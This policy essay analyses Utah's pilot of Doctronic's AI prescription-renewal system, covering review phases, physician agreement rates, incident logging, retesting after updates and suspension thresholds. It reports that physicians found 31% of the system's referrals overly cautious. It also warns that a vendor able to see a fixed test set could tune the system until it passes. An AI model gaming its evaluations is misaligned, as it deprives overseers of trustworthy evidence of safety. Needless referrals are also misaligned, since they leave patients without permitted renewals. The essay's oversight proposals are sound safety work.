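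Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, as a check on 10% of cases. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the system issues them, which is closer to the agreement. The difference matters because a 10% sample of 1,000 patients would cover only 100.

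Accounts also differ on whether the 250 applies to the whole programme or to each type of drug, because the criterion has changed. The agreement originally applied it to the first 250 patients overall, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's revised criterion, each group of medications advances separately once the programme has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, though the office must still approve the move.

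The change is an improvement. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the original rule could have ended the first phase after physicians had reviewed about five patients on them. Even if none of those five cases showed a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 45%. Under the new rule, physicians would review 250 blood-thinner prescriptions before that phase could end.

One weakness is that the office now counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If a patient with three renewals forgets to mention a recent hospital stay, the omission may affect all three. The renewals are not independent tests, so checking 250 prescriptions may reveal less than checking 250 patients would. The office could fix this by counting each patient once per group.

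### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%.

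Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information, but apparently saw no other cases. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it, since nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician approved. The 91% figure is the fairer one to use.

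Doctronic's own physicians did the review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither account of the results gives its size, so readers can't tell how precise the 91% is. If the physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the plausible range would narrow to between 89% and 93%.

It is also unclear what rate would be good enough, since Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no number. Utah set numbers for later pilots. Legion, whose system renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For systems that start new treatments, such as Nolla's acne service, the office requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops",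 the conditions that must always send a patient to a human.

Doctronic's 91% would fail both standards, and its 97% would pass only the second. The comparison is rough because the programmes may count agreement differently and Legion handles a narrower set of drugs. The office tells the public that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but outsiders cannot apply that rule to Doctronic without a numerical benchmark. If the office has since set one, it does not appear to have published it.

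In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe". The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works less well for underserved groups. Until it has that evidence, it opposes renewals without a physician's prior approval.

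The College is right about agreement rates, because Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal from the information that the AI system had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner doesn't mention black stools, the system recommends the renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement. For errors of this kind, the correlation between the system and the physician is close to 1.

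In a better test, physicians would phone a random sample of patients, take a history without seeing the system's version, and obtain recent laboratory results. If 300 such checks found no wrong renewals, the programme could put the failure rate below about 1%. Utah could run this test while physicians still approve everything, so the College's demand for evidence before autonomy is practical.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That makes 91% look better, since 100% would be an unreasonable target if physicians disagree among themselves. It does not address the black stools missing from the history, because two physicians who read the same incomplete history would also agree.

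After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none of the disagreements had rated worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk, based on an analysis Doctronic supplied. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

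Independent results on accuracy are still missing. According to the slides, an outside evaluation had begun, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. Neither the evaluation's results nor the studies appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Logs and incident reports

Once physicians stop approving each renewal, the programme depends on records to find its mistakes. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include how many renewals its system accepted and refused, along with a random selection of redacted excerpts. An investigator tracing a fault through the system's decision log would also need the model version, the exact questions the system asked and the patient's answers. Someone also has to read the logs on a schedule. Anthropic had a record of the false murder tip for ten weeks before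 anyone found it.

Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but its agreement sets no deadline. The rules for Nolla's type of pilot are stricter. The company must report a severe harm or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system immediately goes back to full physician review. Utah could sensibly apply the same rule to renewals.

Even a strict deadline starts only when the company hears about the harm. A patient who bleeds after a renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where nobody may know that an AI system renewed the drug. The programme could contact a sample of patients a month after their renewals and ask whether they have been in hospital. This would also let it estimate the rate of harm, which it can't do from a list of complaints.

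### Testing again after a change

The first 250 reviews are evidence about the system as it was at the time. In a commentary that TechTarget quotes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes that receive less scrutiny than the original product. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already raised one possible change, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious.

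Those referrals amount to about 9% of all requests (31% of 28%), so many patients could benefit. But the change would affect the borderline cases where a wrong approval is most likely, and some patients the system rightly refers today might get an automatic renewal instead. The agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat the 250 reviews after such a change.

Utah could borrow the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker of a medical device ask the agency to approve certain future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will implement and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

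For the renewal system, such a plan might allow the company to reword questions or relax a referral rule for one group of drugs. Before each release, the company would compare the old and new versions on the fixed test set. By the sampling formula, if an update introduces errors into 1% of renewals, a set of 300 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. The set would also need extra borderline cases and extra cases involving blood thinners.

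An outside body should hold the test set, because a company that can see the cases may adjust the system until it passes them. Replacing some cases each year would also help, but the rest must stay the same so that results can be compared between years. The plan should not cover new kinds of drug or permission to change a dose. For these, physicians should start again by reviewing each renewal beforehand.

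If another firm supplies the language model, a contract can lock the version or require notice of updates. Running a few dozen test cases every night would reveal a large change by morning.

### When to suspend the system

Utah's power to end the Doctronic agreement at any time doesn't tell anyone when to use it. Officials who have promoted a pilot, and a company that depends on it, will both find reasons to wait after a bad month, so it helps to agree on thresholds before there is any bad news. For the programme with 10,000 renewals a month, they might be:

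- One missed hard stop, such as a renewal for a patient who reported bleeding, stops automatic renewals for that group of drugs the same day.
- Ten or more wrong renewals in a monthly random sample of 500 return the whole system to review before issue.
- An untested change to the model does the same until the new version passes the fixed test set.
- If reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors, the month's reviews don't count as evidence that the system is safe.

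The second threshold, ten wrong renewals in a monthly sample of 500, is meant for a programme that has decided to tolerate a 1% error rate. At that rate, the sample would contain five wrong renewals on average, and chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3% of months. If the true rate tripled to 3%, the sample would contain ten or more about 93% of the time. A threshold of six would catch smaller increases, but in more than a third of months it would suspend a system that was performing as expected, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

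Severe errors need the first threshold because a rate responds too slowly to them. A single fatal bleed would hardly change the monthly average.

### What checking costs

Checks take physicians' time, and the cost of finding one error depends on how common errors are and how good the reviewers are:

cost per wrong renewal caught = cost per review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

If a review costs $5, 1% of renewals are wrong and physicians catch 80% of those, catching one wrong renewal costs $625 on average. If only 1 in 2,000 is wrong, it costs $12,500. That is easy to justify for preventing a serious bleed, but not for stopping an unnecessary month of the allergy drug cetirizine. Doctronic's list includes both cetirizine and two strong blood thinners, so one review rate for the whole list will be wasteful for some drugs or dangerous for others.

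The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach with several riskier drugs. For blood thinners, it proposes a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at around day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. Patients who take prednisone long-term would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. The system could not renew short courses of steroids by itself.

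Delay can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that failing to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. This is a good reason to make renewals easier, but the whole figure shouldn't be weighed against the pilot's risks, because Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. After the first three months, the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

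The programme could measure the harm from delay by recording how many patients run out of pills while they wait for a physician. If the number is high, the programme could give patients a short supply of lower-risk drugs while the physician checks. A patient on a blood-pressure drug would not miss a week of tablets, and a mistaken renewal would cover only that short supply instead of the 90 days the system can now authorise.
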